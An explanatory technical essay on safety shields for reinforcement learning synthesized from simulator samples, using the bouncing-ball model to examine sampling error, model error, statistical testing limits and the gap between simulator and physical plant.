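# Safety shields synthesized from simulator samples and the gap between simulator and real plant

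## What does a shield built from simulator samples guarantee?

A shield is a software component that keeps a system safe by limiting the actions its controller can take. It maps each state of the system to the set of actions allowed there. Most interest in shields comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The resulting policy, often a neural network, may do very well on average, but nobody can check what it will do in every situation. That check is unnecessary if the shield allows only safe actions. Engineers can use the shield during training, so that the learner chooses only among safe actions (pre-shielding), or add it to a finished policy to replace unsafe choices (post-shielding).

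A shield must predict where each action leads to tell safe actions from unsafe ones, so it always depends on some model. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) write that the guarantees are "always relative to the world model". A world model is any description, hand-written or learned, of how a system's actions change its environment.

One family of shields uses a simulator as its model, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a next state. The method for building the shield runs the simulator without access to its equations. It never uses the plant, which is the physical system that the controller will run, so any guarantee about the plant needs a further argument.

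### The bouncing ball

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, explain the method on a toy problem in which a player has to keep a ball bouncing. The state consists of the ball's height $p$ and velocity $v$, with upward counting as positive. In flight the ball obeys $p' = v$ and $v' = -9.81$. When it hits the ground, its velocity flips sign and it keeps a random 85% to 97% of its speed. This is a hybrid system because it mixes continuous motion (the flight) with jumps (the sudden change in velocity at each bounce).

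The player chooses between *hit* and *no hit* once per control period, which is 0.1 seconds. A hit does nothing unless the ball is at least 4 m up. If the ball is falling at 4 m/s or less, a hit brings it to 4 m/s downward. If it is rising at speed $v$, a hit sends it down at a random speed between $0.9v + 4$ and $v + 4$, so hits on the way up transfer much more energy. The ball counts as dead once it is within 1 cm of the ground and moving at no more than 1 m/s.

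The dead zone is tiny, but the player can lose the ball long before it gets there. To climb back to 4 m, a ball must leave the ground at $\sqrt{2 \cdot 9.81 \cdot 4} \approx 8.9$ m/s, and below that speed no hit can reach it. Suppose a ball is released at rest from 7 m and every bounce is as weak as the model permits. Each bounce then keeps $0.85^2$, or about 72%, of the height, so the ball peaks at 5.1 m and then at 3.7 m. The player therefore has to hit it before the second landing. A filter that looked only 0.1 seconds ahead would allow *no hit* until well past that point. Even with a penalty of 1 per hit and 1,000 for a dead ball, the controller that Brorholt and colleagues trained learned an unsafe strategy.

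### From simulator runs to allowed actions

Looking arbitrarily far ahead over infinitely many states is infeasible, so the method first makes the problem finite by dividing the state space into a grid and treating each cell as a single unit. With cells 0.02 wide in both height and velocity, the ball's state space has roughly 900,000 cells.

The algorithm then places $n$ evenly spaced points per dimension in each cell, which makes $n^k$ points in $k$ dimensions. From every point, it runs the simulator for one control period under each action and records the cell where the run ends. The cells recorded for an action are the starting cell's successors under that action. With $n = 4$ and two actions, the ball requires about 29 million of these very short simulations, which take minutes on a desktop machine.

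Simulating from a few points in a cell can miss some of its successor cells. Take the cell with heights from 5.00 to 5.02 m and upward velocities from 2.08 to 2.10 m/s, and suppose the ball is not hit. After 0.1 seconds, a ball that starts at height $p$ and velocity $v$ has height $p + 0.1v - 0.04905$ and velocity $v - 0.981$. Simulating from the four corners ($n = 2$) finds four of the five successor cells. It misses the cell with heights 5.14 to 5.16 and velocities 1.10 to 1.12, which the ball reaches from only about 1% of the starting cell. Adding midpoints ($n = 3$) happens to find it, because a ball that starts at height 5.00 and velocity 2.09 ends at height 5.15995 and velocity 1.109.

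A random quantity can be treated as one more dimension and sampled evenly too. *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022) instead fixes every bounce at its weakest value. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025), which describes an automatic tool for the method, lets the simulator draw at random and repeats each draw $m$ times. This can miss rare cases, as Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge. For the ball they used $n = 3$ and $m = 1$, which gives nine draws per cell and action. If each of the nine runs includes one bounce, there is a 39% chance that no bounce falls in the weakest tenth of the range.

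With the successor cells in hand, the rest is a safety game between two players. The controller picks an action, an adversary picks one of the successor cells, and the controller wins if the play stays safe forever. The adversary stands in for chance and for the position inside the cell, both of which the controller has to survive whatever they turn out to be. Write $C \xrightarrow{a} C'$ when $C'$ is a successor of $C$ under action $a$, and let $W_0$ be the set of cells that lie wholly inside the safe states. The winning cells are the largest set $W$ that satisfies

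$$W = W_0 \cap \{\, C \mid \exists a\ \forall C' : C \xrightarrow{a} C' \Rightarrow C' \in W \,\}.$$

A cell belongs to $W$ if it is safe now and some action leads only to cells in $W$. This definition refers to $W$ itself, so $W is a fixed point, and we take the largest one because the empty set also satisfies the equation. To compute $W$, we start from $W_0$, delete every cell in which each action has at least one successor outside the current set, and repeat until a round deletes nothing. The process stops because the grid is finite and the set only shrinks. For the ball, the deletions spread outward from the dead zone, one control period per round, until they cover all the low-energy states from which no hit can keep it safe.

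The shield then follows directly. In a cell $C$ it allows the actions

$$\nu(C) = \{\, a \mid \forall C' : C \xrightarrow{a} C' \Rightarrow C' \in W \,\},$$

and at run time the controller looks up the cell that contains the current state. In most winning cells both actions are allowed. Only a narrow band of cells, all of them above 4 m, forces a hit.

### Where the theorem stops

Brorholt and colleagues prove a theorem that would apply if the successor relation were exact, meaning that $C \xrightarrow{a} C'$ holds whenever some state in $C$ can move to some state in $C'$ under $a$ with positive probability density. In that case, if $\nu$ is a safe strategy for the exact game, then the rule "find the cell of the current state and apply $\nu$ there" is a safe strategy for the modelled system. This guarantee is not probabilistic and has no time limit.

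But the exact relation is impractical or impossible to compute for most hybrid systems. For the ball, computing it requires deciding a logical formula over the real numbers, which is possible but may take doubly exponential time. If the dynamics include trigonometric functions, the problem becomes undecidable. Brorholt tried to derive the ball's relation symbolically and got intermediate expressions hundreds of lines long. Rigorous tools can compute a relation that includes every real successor and possibly some extra ones, but this took 41 hours for the ball, compared with 19 minutes for sampling on the same grid. Users of sampling call it the "barbaric method", a name they credit to the computer scientist Oded Maler.

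Samples can miss successors, in which case the theorem no longer applies. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on statistical evidence from simulated runs instead.

The plant, the simulator, and the sampled game that the algorithm solves are three different things. Sampling error between the simulator and the game consists of successor cells that the simulator could reach but no sample hit, like the fifth cell in the example above. Model error is any difference between what the plant and the simulator do from the same state and action.

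More samples reduce only the sampling error. If the real ball, for whatever reason, loses an extra 0.02 m/s in every control period, the one-step gap (the distance between the simulated and real next states) is about 0.02 m/s. From height 5.00 and velocity 2.08, the simulator ends the period at 1.099 m/s and the real ball at 1.079 m/s. The real ball's cell is not among the five true successors, let alone the four that the corner samples found. Raising $n$ to a million would not add that cell to the successors found, because every sample would still come from the same simulator.

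The 2023 abstract describes the samples as picked from the "true transition function", which is correct of the mathematical model but misleading to a reader who has a physical ball in mind. Brorholt and colleagues are more careful in the later tool paper, where they claim that the sampled relation contains no false successors only on the assumption that the simulator is numerically sound.

The errors also differ in direction. Missing successors can only make the shield more permissive, since fewer successors mean fewer deletions from $W$. Model error can make it more permissive or more cautious. The grid makes it more cautious, sometimes severely, because if a single state in a cell can reach a losing cell under some action, the shield forbids that action in the whole cell. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) describes a grid over the ball's mechanical energy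 and velocity that works well, and notes that a grid over energy and height marks every cell unsafe. Presumably this is because energy and height together don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling.

Brorholt hoped that the grid's conservatism would make up for a few missed successors, and this is partly right. Going from 16 to 256 points per cell changed the result in only 88 of 520,000 cells. A missed successor does harm only when it lies outside $W$ while all the sampled successors lie inside, which can happen only near the edge of $W$. Unfortunately, the shield also blocks actions only near the edge.

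### A condition that carries safety over to the plant

What would have to be true for the plant itself to stay safe? The theorem can't answer that, since it concerns the modelled system. But its proof needs surprisingly little, and the same reasoning works for the plant under one requirement, the transfer condition:

> For every cell $C$ in $W$, action $a$ in $\nu(C)$ and state $x$ in $C$, each state the plant can reach from $x$ under $a$ in one control period lies in a cell that is a successor of $C$ under $a$ in the game.

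If this holds and the plant starts in a cell of $W$, the plant is safe at every decision. The proof is by induction. Suppose the plant's state at decision $t$ lies in a cell $C_t$ of $W$. By the definition of $W$, this cell contains only safe states and $\nu(C_t)$ contains at least one action. The controller takes some action $a$ from $\nu(C_t)$. By the transfer condition, the next state lies in a cell $C_{t+1}$ that is a successor of $C_t$ under $a$ in the game. By the definition of $\nu$, every such successor belongs to $W$, so the plant is again in a cell of $W$ at decision $t+1$.

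The proof depends only on the plant and the finished table of successors, not on how the table was obtained. If the mathematical model takes the plant's place and the table is the exact successor relation, the condition holds by definition, and the result is the theorem of Brorholt and colleagues. The simulator doesn't have to be exact. A real next state may differ from the simulated one as long as it lands in a cell that the game already counted as a successor. One natural way to tolerate larger differences is to enlarge each simulated successor by an error bound before deciding which cells it reaches.

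Control theorists have studied the same requirement in a more general form. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, define a relation between a plant and a finite abstraction of it. For a grid, the relation requires that the plant can execute every action the abstraction permits in a cell, and that the abstract successors include every cell the plant can reach. They prove that any controller that works on the abstraction then works on the plant by looking up the current cell, for safety and for much richer goals. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) describes the special case of safety, in which the concrete controller at state $x$ does what the abstract controller does at the cell of $x$.

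Reissig and colleagues also prove a converse, that the relation must hold if every controller that works on the abstraction is to work on the plant. A weaker condition suffices for one particular shield, because the induction holds whenever the real next state lies in $W$, even if the game did not count that state's cell as a successor.

This weaker version matters for the shortcut of simulating only the weakest bounce. A real ball that keeps 95% of its speed will often land in a cell that the table doesn't list, so the transfer condition as stated fails. The shield may still be fine, provided that a stronger bounce never takes the ball out of $W$, which is a separate assumption even if it sounds obvious. The edge of the ball's winning region has a staircase shape, which Brorholt tentatively attributes to timing: the player can swing only once every 0.1 seconds, and a ball with more energy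 may be at a worse point of its arc when the player can next swing.

The table also depends on some smaller assumptions. Every point in the cells of $W_0$ has to be safe, and the tool of Brorholt and colleagues checks this at sample points too, but the check is exact when the model marks failure with a separate discrete state, as it does for the ball. A fast ball can also leave the grid. The tool sends such runs to a dummy cell, and one of its options counts that cell as safe. Choosing that option assumes that the plant is safe outside the grid, which no simulation has tested.

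The induction also covers only the moments of decision. Brorholt points out that the ball can pass through cells outside $W$ between two decisions without contradicting the induction. This hardly matters for the ball, since a dead ball stays dead and will still be dead at the next decision. It would matter for a robot arm that clips an obstacle and clears it 0.05 seconds later. The usual remedy is to add a margin. For example, *Scalable and Approximation-free Symbolic Control for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2025) tightens the specification by $\bar{u}h/2 + \eta$, where $\bar{u}$ bounds the input, $h$ is the sampling period and $\eta$ is the quantization parameter, so that safety at the sampling instants implies safety in between.

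### Why one-step errors need not pile up

Anyone who has watched a long simulation drift away from reality may find it odd that a condition on single periods could secure safety forever. The difference lies in measurement. A long open-loop prediction feeds each predicted state into the next prediction, so errors feed on earlier errors. Suppose that each period adds an error of at most $e$, and that two nearby states move apart by at most a factor $L$ per period. After $T$ periods the prediction can be off by as much as

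$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1}).$$

With $L = 1.05$ and $T = 100$, that is about 2,600 times $e$. Bounces make this worse, because a ball that touches down just before the end of a period is already rising when the period ends, while one that touches down just after is still falling at full speed.

At run time, the controller measures the state at each decision and looks up the cell that contains it, so the shield relies only on a prediction of the next 0.1 seconds. For the ball that loses an extra 0.02 m/s per period, an open-loop prediction over 120 seconds, or 1,200 decisions, would be off by 24 m/s if the losses simply added up. The shield's prediction is off by 0.02 m/s at every decision, because each measurement already includes the earlier losses. As the ball runs low on energy, the measured state drifts towards the edge of $W$, and the shield starts to require hits.

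Even a small error can matter. In the example, 0.02 m/s is the full width of a cell, so the transfer condition can fail in any period, and near the edge of $W$ one failure can put the plant in a cell where the shield has no allowed action. Könighofer and colleagues advise designers to define a fallback for that case, such as braking or landing, but a fallback carries no guarantee of its own. One-step errors also do build on each other in one place, the computation of $W$. If the game wrongly keeps one cell, it may also keep the cells that lead there, and then the cells that lead to those. The transfer condition rules this out by requiring the table to be right in every cell of $W$ under every allowed action, which is hard to achieve with hundreds of thousands of rows.

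The argument also holds only if the measurement is accurate. If the sensor places the ball in a neighbouring cell, the controller applies the allowed actions of the wrong cell and the induction fails at its first step. This is more likely with a fine grid. If rows are 2 cm high, a height sensor with errors of up to 5 mm can report the wrong row for half of all heights. Reissig and colleagues observe that a method cannot be robust to measurement error if it relies on a lookup that assigns each state to exactly one cell, and the ball's shield uses such a lookup.

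They also show that adding the sensor noise to the dynamics, as if the plant itself were jittering, and solving the game for that noisier plant can produce a controller that fails in the real loop. In their counterexample, a system must reach a goal, and its sensor can confuse two states, $b$ and $c$, that need different actions. A controller that picks the right action in each state solves the noisier problem. In the real loop, however, the plant can stay in $c$ while the sensor keeps reporting $b$, so the controller repeats the wrong action forever. The noise has to go into the lookup instead. Each cell must stand for every true state that the sensor might report as lying in it, and the successors must include every cell that the sensor might report next.

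## What have published sampled shields claimed and been tested against?

The transfer condition requires a correct table of successors, but sampling does not prove that a table is correct. Most people who build shields this way acknowledge this. In the abstract of their 2023 paper, Brorholt and colleagues write that "hard safety guarantees are out of reach" and offer "strong statistical safety guarantees" instead. By "statistically safe" they mean that a large number of simulated runs under the shield produced no violation. They attribute the weaker claim to sampling error, and touch on model error only when they remark that it is realistic to assume a model.

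In their 2025 paper on the tool UPPAAL COSHY, Brorholt and colleagues add the assumption that the simulator is numerically sound, which concerns only its arithmetic. If this assumption fails, a rounding or integration error can put a simulated run in a cell that the modelled system can't reach, and the table then contains false successors as well as missing ones.

These papers use terms that suggest more than they claim. The tool paper defines a shield as a strategy whose every outcome is safe, but it also calls whatever the tool outputs a shield, when by that definition the outputs are only candidates. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* goes further and calls its shields "sound", with guarantees that "transfer to the original system". The "original system" is the same model before a change of coordinates, not the real plant. The paper computes a shield in new coordinates,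 such as energy and velocity, and proves that it remains safe in the old ones. The proof also assumes exact successor sets, while the implementation samples them.

### A million games with a random player

The main evidence in the 2023 paper comes from statistical model checking, which uses many simulated runs to estimate the probability of a violation, with a confidence interval. Brorholt and colleagues ran each shield for $10^6$ episodes with an agent that chose at random among the actions the shield allowed. They preferred a random agent because a trained one may have learned to act safely by itself, in which case the shield would rarely affect its choices.

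For the bouncing ball with cells 0.02 wide, testing found an unsafe run when the table was built from corner samples alone ($n = 2$ points per dimension), but none with 4, 8 or 16 points per dimension. With cells 0.01 wide, testing found no unsafe runs even at $n = 2$.

The other three models are more practical. In cruise control, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing, while the car in front speeds up and slows down freely. The DC-DC boost converter raises 10 volts to 15 and has to keep its output within half a volt of that. The oil pump has to keep the volume in a tank between two limits while consumption follows a 20-second pattern with random disturbances. None of the shielded runs on these models was unsafe. At some coarse settings there was no shield to test, because the system's starting state was outside the game's winning cells $W$.

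On the converter's coarsest grid, the table built with $n = 2$ gave a shield that passed all million runs. With $n = 3$, which adds the midpoints, the algorithm found more successors and classified the starting state as already lost. So the $n = 2$ table lacked successors that mattered to the game, and the test didn't reveal this. Presumably the coarse grid made the game much too pessimistic, and the missing successors happened to offset some of that. The transfer argument needs a complete table, and passing the test is weaker evidence of completeness than of the safety of simulated runs under this shield.

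In a second experiment, Brorholt and colleagues measured completeness directly. They drew $10^8$ random states of the ball, simulated one control period from each under a random action, and checked whether the table listed the cell where the ball ended up. With $n = 3$ and cells up to 1 wide, it did more than 99% of the time. A 120-second game has 1,200 decisions, so even a 0.5% miss rate would mean about six unlisted transitions per game. If the ball survives these transitions, it is because they nearly always end in $W$ anyway.

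A random agent may also not be the hardest test. In the tool paper, Brorholt and colleagues remark that random choice under the ball's shield leads to more hits than necessary. Extra hits add energy, and a ball with plenty of energy is usually far from the region where the shield intervenes. An agent that hits only when the shield forces it to would be a harder test. The tool paper's ball test comes closer to this, using an agent trained to hit as rarely as possible, which needs about 35 hits per game, but it has only 10,000 runs. The paper also reports 10,000 runs without a violation for each of its other three models: the boost converter, a random walk against the clock, and a small water tank.

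### What the intervals support

How much can a test with no failures prove? If each run fails independently with probability $p$, then $N$ runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^N$. A two-sided 99% interval leaves half a percent on each side, so its upper limit for $p$ solves $(1-p)^N = 0.005$, which gives

$$p = 1 - 0.005^{1/N} \approx \frac{5.3}{N}.$$

If a million runs are all safe, the upper limit on the failure rate is 5.3 per million, so the probability of a safe run is at least 99.9995%. Brorholt and colleagues report this figure for cruise control, the converter and the pump. For the ball they report 99.9999%, from the same number of runs at the same confidence level. That must be a mistake, since it would take about 5.3 million runs, all safe, to support that figure. If the true failure rate were one in a million, a million runs would all be safe 37% of the time.

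The tool paper errs in the other direction, by understating the shield's safety. For 10,000 runs without a failure, the formula gives a failure probability of at most 0.00053, which is what UPPAAL returned for the ball. The shield is therefore at least 99.947% safe, but the caption of the results table says 99.47%, apparently with a digit missing. The caption's claim is still true, but it allows a failure probability ten times higher than the data support.

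These percentages are per run, so their meaning depends on how long a run lasts. A million ball games of 120 seconds add up to 3.8 years of play, and the resulting interval is compatible with one lost ball about every 260 days. With 10,000 games, it is compatible with one every 63 hours. For the converter, the 2023 paper reports costs over runs of 120 microseconds. If the safety test used runs of the same length, a million of them cover only two minutes of operation. The interval would then be compatible with a violation every 23 seconds on average, so "99.9995% safe" may mean very little for a device that is supposed to run for years.

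More runs would narrow the interval, but they can't provide the exact game's guarantee of safety with no time limit. Any constant failure rate above zero eventually leads to a failure.

### Why the plant cannot affect the result

Within its limits, this kind of test is a good check for sampling error. The synthesis algorithm starts its simulations from a fixed set of points in each cell, while a test run passes through whatever states the dynamics lead to. If the table misses a successor outside $W$, a test run may reach it, and the shield will have let the system leave its winning region. This plausibly explains the unsafe run at $n = 2$.

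The test can't do the same for model error. The algorithm builds the table by running the simulator, and the test runs the simulator again with the resulting shield in place. Neither step uses the plant, so the plant's behavior doesn't affect the probability of passing.

Suppose the player's bat is broken, so that *hit* has no effect in reality. In the tool paper, Brorholt and colleagues first trained an agent on cost alone. It learned never to hit and lost the ball in all 10,000 runs. A player with a broken bat would do equally badly under any shield. The shield would still go a million test games without a loss, because the bat works in the simulator.

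Much smaller mismatches can also put the real failure probability far outside the interval. Suppose a simulator matches the plant except in one decision per million, when the plant does something entirely different. Over 1,200 decisions, the chance of at least one such event is about 0.12%. If every such event were fatal, the real failure probability per game would be more than 200 times the limit established by the million clean runs. Most mismatches won't be fatal, but the test doesn't show which ones are.

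In the 2023 experiments, the synthesis and the test were slightly independent. Brorholt and colleagues wrote the synthesis code in the programming language Julia, and used UPPAAL Stratego, a tool that learns control strategies from simulated runs, for the learning and the statistical model checking. Because the equations were written in two programs, a typing error in one might have shown up as a violation, but a wrong physical assumption copied into both would not have. UPPAAL COSHY uses a single UPPAAL model for both synthesis and testing, which leaves less opportunity for typing errors but removes the cross-check that could have caught them.

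The agents also learn in the same simulator. In cruise control, the agent that trained under the shield had 39% lower costs than an agent that the shield corrected only after training. Lower cost means following the front car more closely, and the model determines the distance at which the shield intervenes. An agent that has learned to follow as closely as the shield allows will probably spend much of its time at distances where a small model error matters most.

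### Were the industrial cases ever run on hardware?

The "two industrial examples" in the 2023 abstract, which the introduction calls real-world cases, are the converter and the oil pump. These labels describe where the models came from. Brorholt and colleagues took the converter from a 2013 paper on power electronics and the pump from a 2012 case study, and ran all their experiments on a desktop computer. The tool paper accurately says that the converter "models a real circuit", but reports no test on one. For future work, the 2023 paper proposes more complex systems and formal verification of the resulting strategies, but doesn't mention hardware.

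The oil pump model is a partial exception to the neglect of the real plant. It includes a random disturbance because nobody knows the exact consumption, so the shield has to handle a range of consumption rates. But the test draws from that same range, so it can't show whether real consumption ever falls outside it.

The names of other models can also mislead. The "satellite" in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* is a point that circles the origin, with controls that multiply its distance from the origin by 0.99 or 1.01. It is a good benchmark for a change of coordinates, which is its purpose. The paper's experiments compare grid sizes, computing times and learning results.

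Brorholt and most of the co-authors work at Aalborg University in Denmark, where other projects have come closer to physical equipment. *Toolchain for User-Centered Intelligent Floor Heating Control*, by Agesen, Larsen and colleagues, describes a demonstrator with a commercial gateway, a relay box and a real valve. The controller did not use a sampled shield. UPPAAL Stratego computed a new heating strategy every 15 minutes, and the valves moved accordingly. The valves copied their virtual counterparts in a simulated house, which ran at one simulated minute per real second, and no real room was heated. Agesen and colleagues report temperatures 37% to 52% closer to the user's wishes by their measure, also in simulated houses.

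*Towards Model-Driven Heat Pump Control in a Multi-Story Building*, by Hasrat, Andersen and colleagues, fits a thermal model to a year of sensor readings from six occupied apartments. It estimates that a Stratego controller would cut energy costs by 43% compared with the existing one, and recommends re-estimating the model's coefficients regularly as the building changes. Again there is no shield, and a failure here, such as a cold living room, would be much less serious than a car crash.

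The Aalborg group does not appear to have published a trial of a sampled shield on physical hardware. The published results therefore leave open whether the shields would fail there, and "no violations in a million runs" should not count as an answer.

### Where other shields get their models

The same question applies to other kinds of shield, but it doesn't arise for some of them because the plant is itself a program. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, June 2026) presents a toolchain that includes a set of gridworlds, simple environments in which an agent moves from tile to tile. The toolchain automatically translates each gridworld into a formal model. A solver then computes the risk of every action in every state without sampling, and the shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

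Pranger and Könighofer describe the environment and its model as "aligned by construction", which is true of their gridworlds. If the translation from environment to model is correct, there is no model error, because the program the agent acts in is the plant. Their test results are consistent with this. In a world with slippery tiles next to lava, shields with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% allowed a few accidents during training, as such thresholds permit. In a second world, with a patrolling opponent and a threshold of zero, the agent reliably learned to avoid capture.

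They also write that the shield enforces its threshold "regardless of environment behaviour". This covers every move that the model allows the opponent, but no others. For future work, they want automatic translations for other libraries, including the robotics library Isaac Lab. A shield built from such a translation would fit the simulated robot exactly, but it would not reduce the difference between the simulated and the physical robot. They call constructing faithful models a formidable challenge for environments in general.

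Model predictive shielding works during operation instead of computing a table in advance. Before each action, it predicts whether a trusted backup controller could still return the system to a safe region afterwards. If not, the backup controller takes over. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* that this method assumes a known and deterministic environment. A statistical version handles randomness by sampling from a known stochastic model, but they note that it scales poorly when the required safety level is high. The formula above suggests why. A limit of one failure in a million requires about five million failure-free samples, and this shield would need them while the system waits for its next action.

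Their own shield learns its model from the agent's experience, but it must still be given a backup controller and a region that the controller never leaves. They tested it on standard control benchmarks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

Some shields have been tested physically. *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a shield for robot navigation that builds on model predictive control, a technique that plans ahead with a model of the system. The shield was tested in several simulated environments and then in a real-world experiment. The paper measures success in simulation by the ratio of goals reached to collisions, so the shield is meant to keep collisions few, and the paper doesn't claim that it rules them out. This is a weaker claim than those made for the sampled shields, but the shield has had at least some testing on a real plant.

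| Shield | Where its model comes from | What takes the plant's place in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled shields (2023), Brorholt and colleagues | Hand-written hybrid models | The same models, $10^6$ runs per shield |
| UPPAAL COSHY (2025), Brorholt and colleagues | Hand-written UPPAAL models | The same models, 10,000 runs each |
| Gridworld toolchain, Pranger and Könighofer | Automatic translation of the benchmark | The benchmark itself |
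| Model predictive shielding, as described by Goodall and Belardinelli | Dynamics assumed known | An environment assumed to match the model |
| Recovery-based shield, Goodall and Belardinelli | Learned from experience, with a given backup controller and safe region | Control benchmarks |
| *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* | Model inside a predictive controller | Simulated environments, then a real-world experiment |

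## How does a wrong parameter make a shield permit unsafe actions?

A simulator with the right equations can still predict the plant's behavior incorrectly if its parameter values are wrong. In the bouncing-ball model, the least certain parameter is the fraction of its speed that the ball keeps at a bounce. The model uses a range of 85% to 97%, but suppose the real ball can keep as little as 83%.

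Brorholt and colleagues don't work out this case, so the calculation below is not a published result. It applies the rules of their model by hand, but simplifies the game by ignoring the grid and letting the player swing at any moment instead of once every 0.1 seconds.

### Two percentage points at the bounce

Let $b$ be the smallest fraction of its speed that the ball may keep at a bounce, and let $v$ be its upward speed as it passes 4 m, the lowest height at which a hit works. The weakest hit sends it down at $0.9v + 4$. Falling 4 m adds $2 \cdot 9.81 \cdot 4 = 78.48$ to the square of its speed, the bounce multiplies the square by $b^2$, and the climb back to 4 m takes 78.48 off again. The ball returns at least as fast as it left if

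$$b^2\left((0.9v+4)^2 + 78.48\right) \ge v^2 + 78.48.$$

No other timing is better for the player. In the worst case, a hit on a rising ball adds $16 + 7.2v - 0.19v^2$ to the square of its speed. At the speeds that matter here, this amount grows with $v$, so it is largest at the bottom of the hitting zone, where a rising ball is fastest. A hit on a falling ball adds at most 16.

For $b = 0.85$ the inequality becomes $0.415v^2 - 5.20v + 10.2 \le 0$, which holds from about 2.44 to 10.1 m/s. A ball that passes 4 m at less than 2.44 m/s comes back slower each time, until it no longer comes back. A ball faster than 10.1 m/s is still safe, because it slows down towards that speed. For $b = 0.83$ the range shrinks to 4.52–6.70 m/s, so the ball is safe only if it passes 4 m at about 4.5 m/s or more. At $b \approx 0.828$ the two ends of the range meet, and below that no strategy is safe in the worst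 case.

The same formula shows when the player can safely skip a hit. The ball must still return to 4 m fast enough for later hits to keep it bouncing.

| Smallest fraction kept, $b$ | Lowest safe speed at 4 m if the player hits every time | Lowest speed at 4 m at which skipping one hit is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.34 m/s | 4.31 m/s |
| 0.87 | 1.42 m/s | 5.28 m/s |
| 0.85 | 2.44 m/s | 6.20 m/s |
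| 0.84 | 3.18 m/s | 6.86 m/s |
| 0.83 | 4.52 m/s | 8.07 m/s |
| 0.82 | none | none |

A shield built with a parameter value of 0.85 wrongly certifies as safe every ball that passes 4 m at between 2.44 and 4.52 m/s. It also allows *no hit* from 6.20 m/s upward, although with the real ball this action is safe only from 8.07 m/s.

Suppose a ball passes 4 m at 7 m/s. The simulator predicts that, without a hit, it will return at 3.69 m/s or more, well above the 2.44 m/s threshold, so the shield allows *no hit*. If the real ball keeps only 83% of its speed at each bounce, it returns at 3.06 m/s. This is still safe according to the shield, which now requires a hit. With the weakest hits, the ball returns at 2.64 m/s and then at 1.90 m/s, which is outside the winning region, so the shield has no allowed action. If the player hits it anyway, its next bounce peaks at 3.90 m, just out of reach. A hit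 on the first pass would have kept the ball bouncing indefinitely.

The 0.1-second wait between decisions makes the true requirement stricter. A ball may pass 4 m just after a decision and lose almost 1 m/s before the next one. If that happened on every pass, the lowest safe speed for $b = 0.85$ would rise from 2.44 to about 4.1 m/s, and no speed would be safe for $b$ below about 0.841. At $b = 0.83$, the ball gains less than 0.05 m/s per pass with a perfectly timed hit, and swinging 0.015 seconds late cancels the gain. So a player who can swing ten times a second almost certainly has no safe strategy at $b = 0.83$. The published model does allow a safe strategy, but its worst bounce is close to the point where none would exist.

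### Where an error does harm, and in which direction

In most states the wrong parameter makes no difference. At 9 m/s *no hit* is safe with either value of $b$, and at 5 m/s a hit is necessary with either value. The shield wrongly permits *no hit* only at speeds between the old threshold and the new one, where a controller that is penalized for every hit can avoid a penalty by taking the unsafe action.

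The size of the band depends on how close the parameter is to its critical value. Lowering $b$ from 0.90 to 0.87 raises the lowest safe speed by about 1.1 m/s. Lowering it from 0.84 to 0.83 raises that speed by 1.3 m/s, and at 0.82 there is no safe region. Knowing that the parameter is accurate to 2% is therefore of little use without knowing how far the safe region moves within that 2%.

The direction of a parameter error matters as much as its size. If the real ball never keeps less than 87%, the simulator is too pessimistic. The shield then requires unnecessary hits between 5.28 and 6.20 m/s, but does no other harm. This suggests an easy remedy of entering a pessimistic value whenever a parameter is in doubt.

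The remedy requires knowing which parameter value is pessimistic, which depends on the safety property as well as the physics. In UPPAAL COSHY, the user can declare it unsafe for the ball to leave the grid. Brorholt and colleagues show that the resulting shield forbids hitting a ball that is already too fast. Under that rule, a ball that bounces more than expected is also dangerous, so neither end of the parameter's range is pessimistic in every state.

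A drone of uncertain mass has the same problem. A light drone reacts more strongly to a given thrust and may overshoot, while a heavy one takes longer to brake. Simulating only the worst value, as the 2023 method does for bounces, is sound only if the same value is worst in every state.

### What the cells absorb by accident

Rounding to whole cells can compensate for a slightly wrong parameter, just as it can for a few missed successors. For example, a ball that the player hits at 3 m/s with the weakest hit reaches the ground at about 11.1 m/s. An error of 0.001 in $b$ changes the rebound by 0.011 m/s, about half the width of a 0.02 m/s cell, and rounding may well compensate for that. An error of 0.02 changes the rebound by 0.22 m/s, or eleven cells.

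On a coarser grid, a larger parameter error can go undetected because it may leave the ball in the same cell. In an appendix to the tool paper, Brorholt and colleagues build a ball shield with 1,300 cells by replacing height with mechanical energy. Each cell is 4 joules wide for a 1 kg ball. The 0.02 error changes the energy after the bounce by about 2 joules, or half a cell, so whether it puts the ball in a different energy cell depends on where in its cell the simulated ball's energy falls.

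Engineers can't quote the tolerance as a safety margin because it equals the distance between the outermost simulated landing point and the border of its cell, which can be anything from zero to a full cell width. Among the hundreds of thousands of entries in the table, some will have almost no tolerance. The tolerance also shrinks when an engineer refines the grid, usually to make the shield more permissive. A deliberate margin would need a bound on the one-step gap between the simulator and the real plant, which the grid doesn't provide.

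### Does a model from first principles settle the matter?

Brorholt and colleagues say it is realistic to assume a model because models typically come from first principles and their formalism can represent uncertainty by probabilities. This defence is reasonable, and it is entirely convincing for the free-fall part of the ball model, since nobody doubts those equations at these heights.

We know from physics that the ball loses energy when it bounces, but the coefficient of restitution, which determines how much it keeps, has to be measured. In *The Coefficient of Restitution as a Fluctuating Quantity*, Montaine, Heckel and colleagues (2011) had a robot drop a small steel ball onto a hard plate thousands of times, and computed the coefficient from the sound of about 220,000 bounces. They note that textbooks and simulations often treat it as a constant of the material. In their data, it fell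 as the impact speed rose and varied widely even at a fixed speed, with larger deviations below the average than above it.

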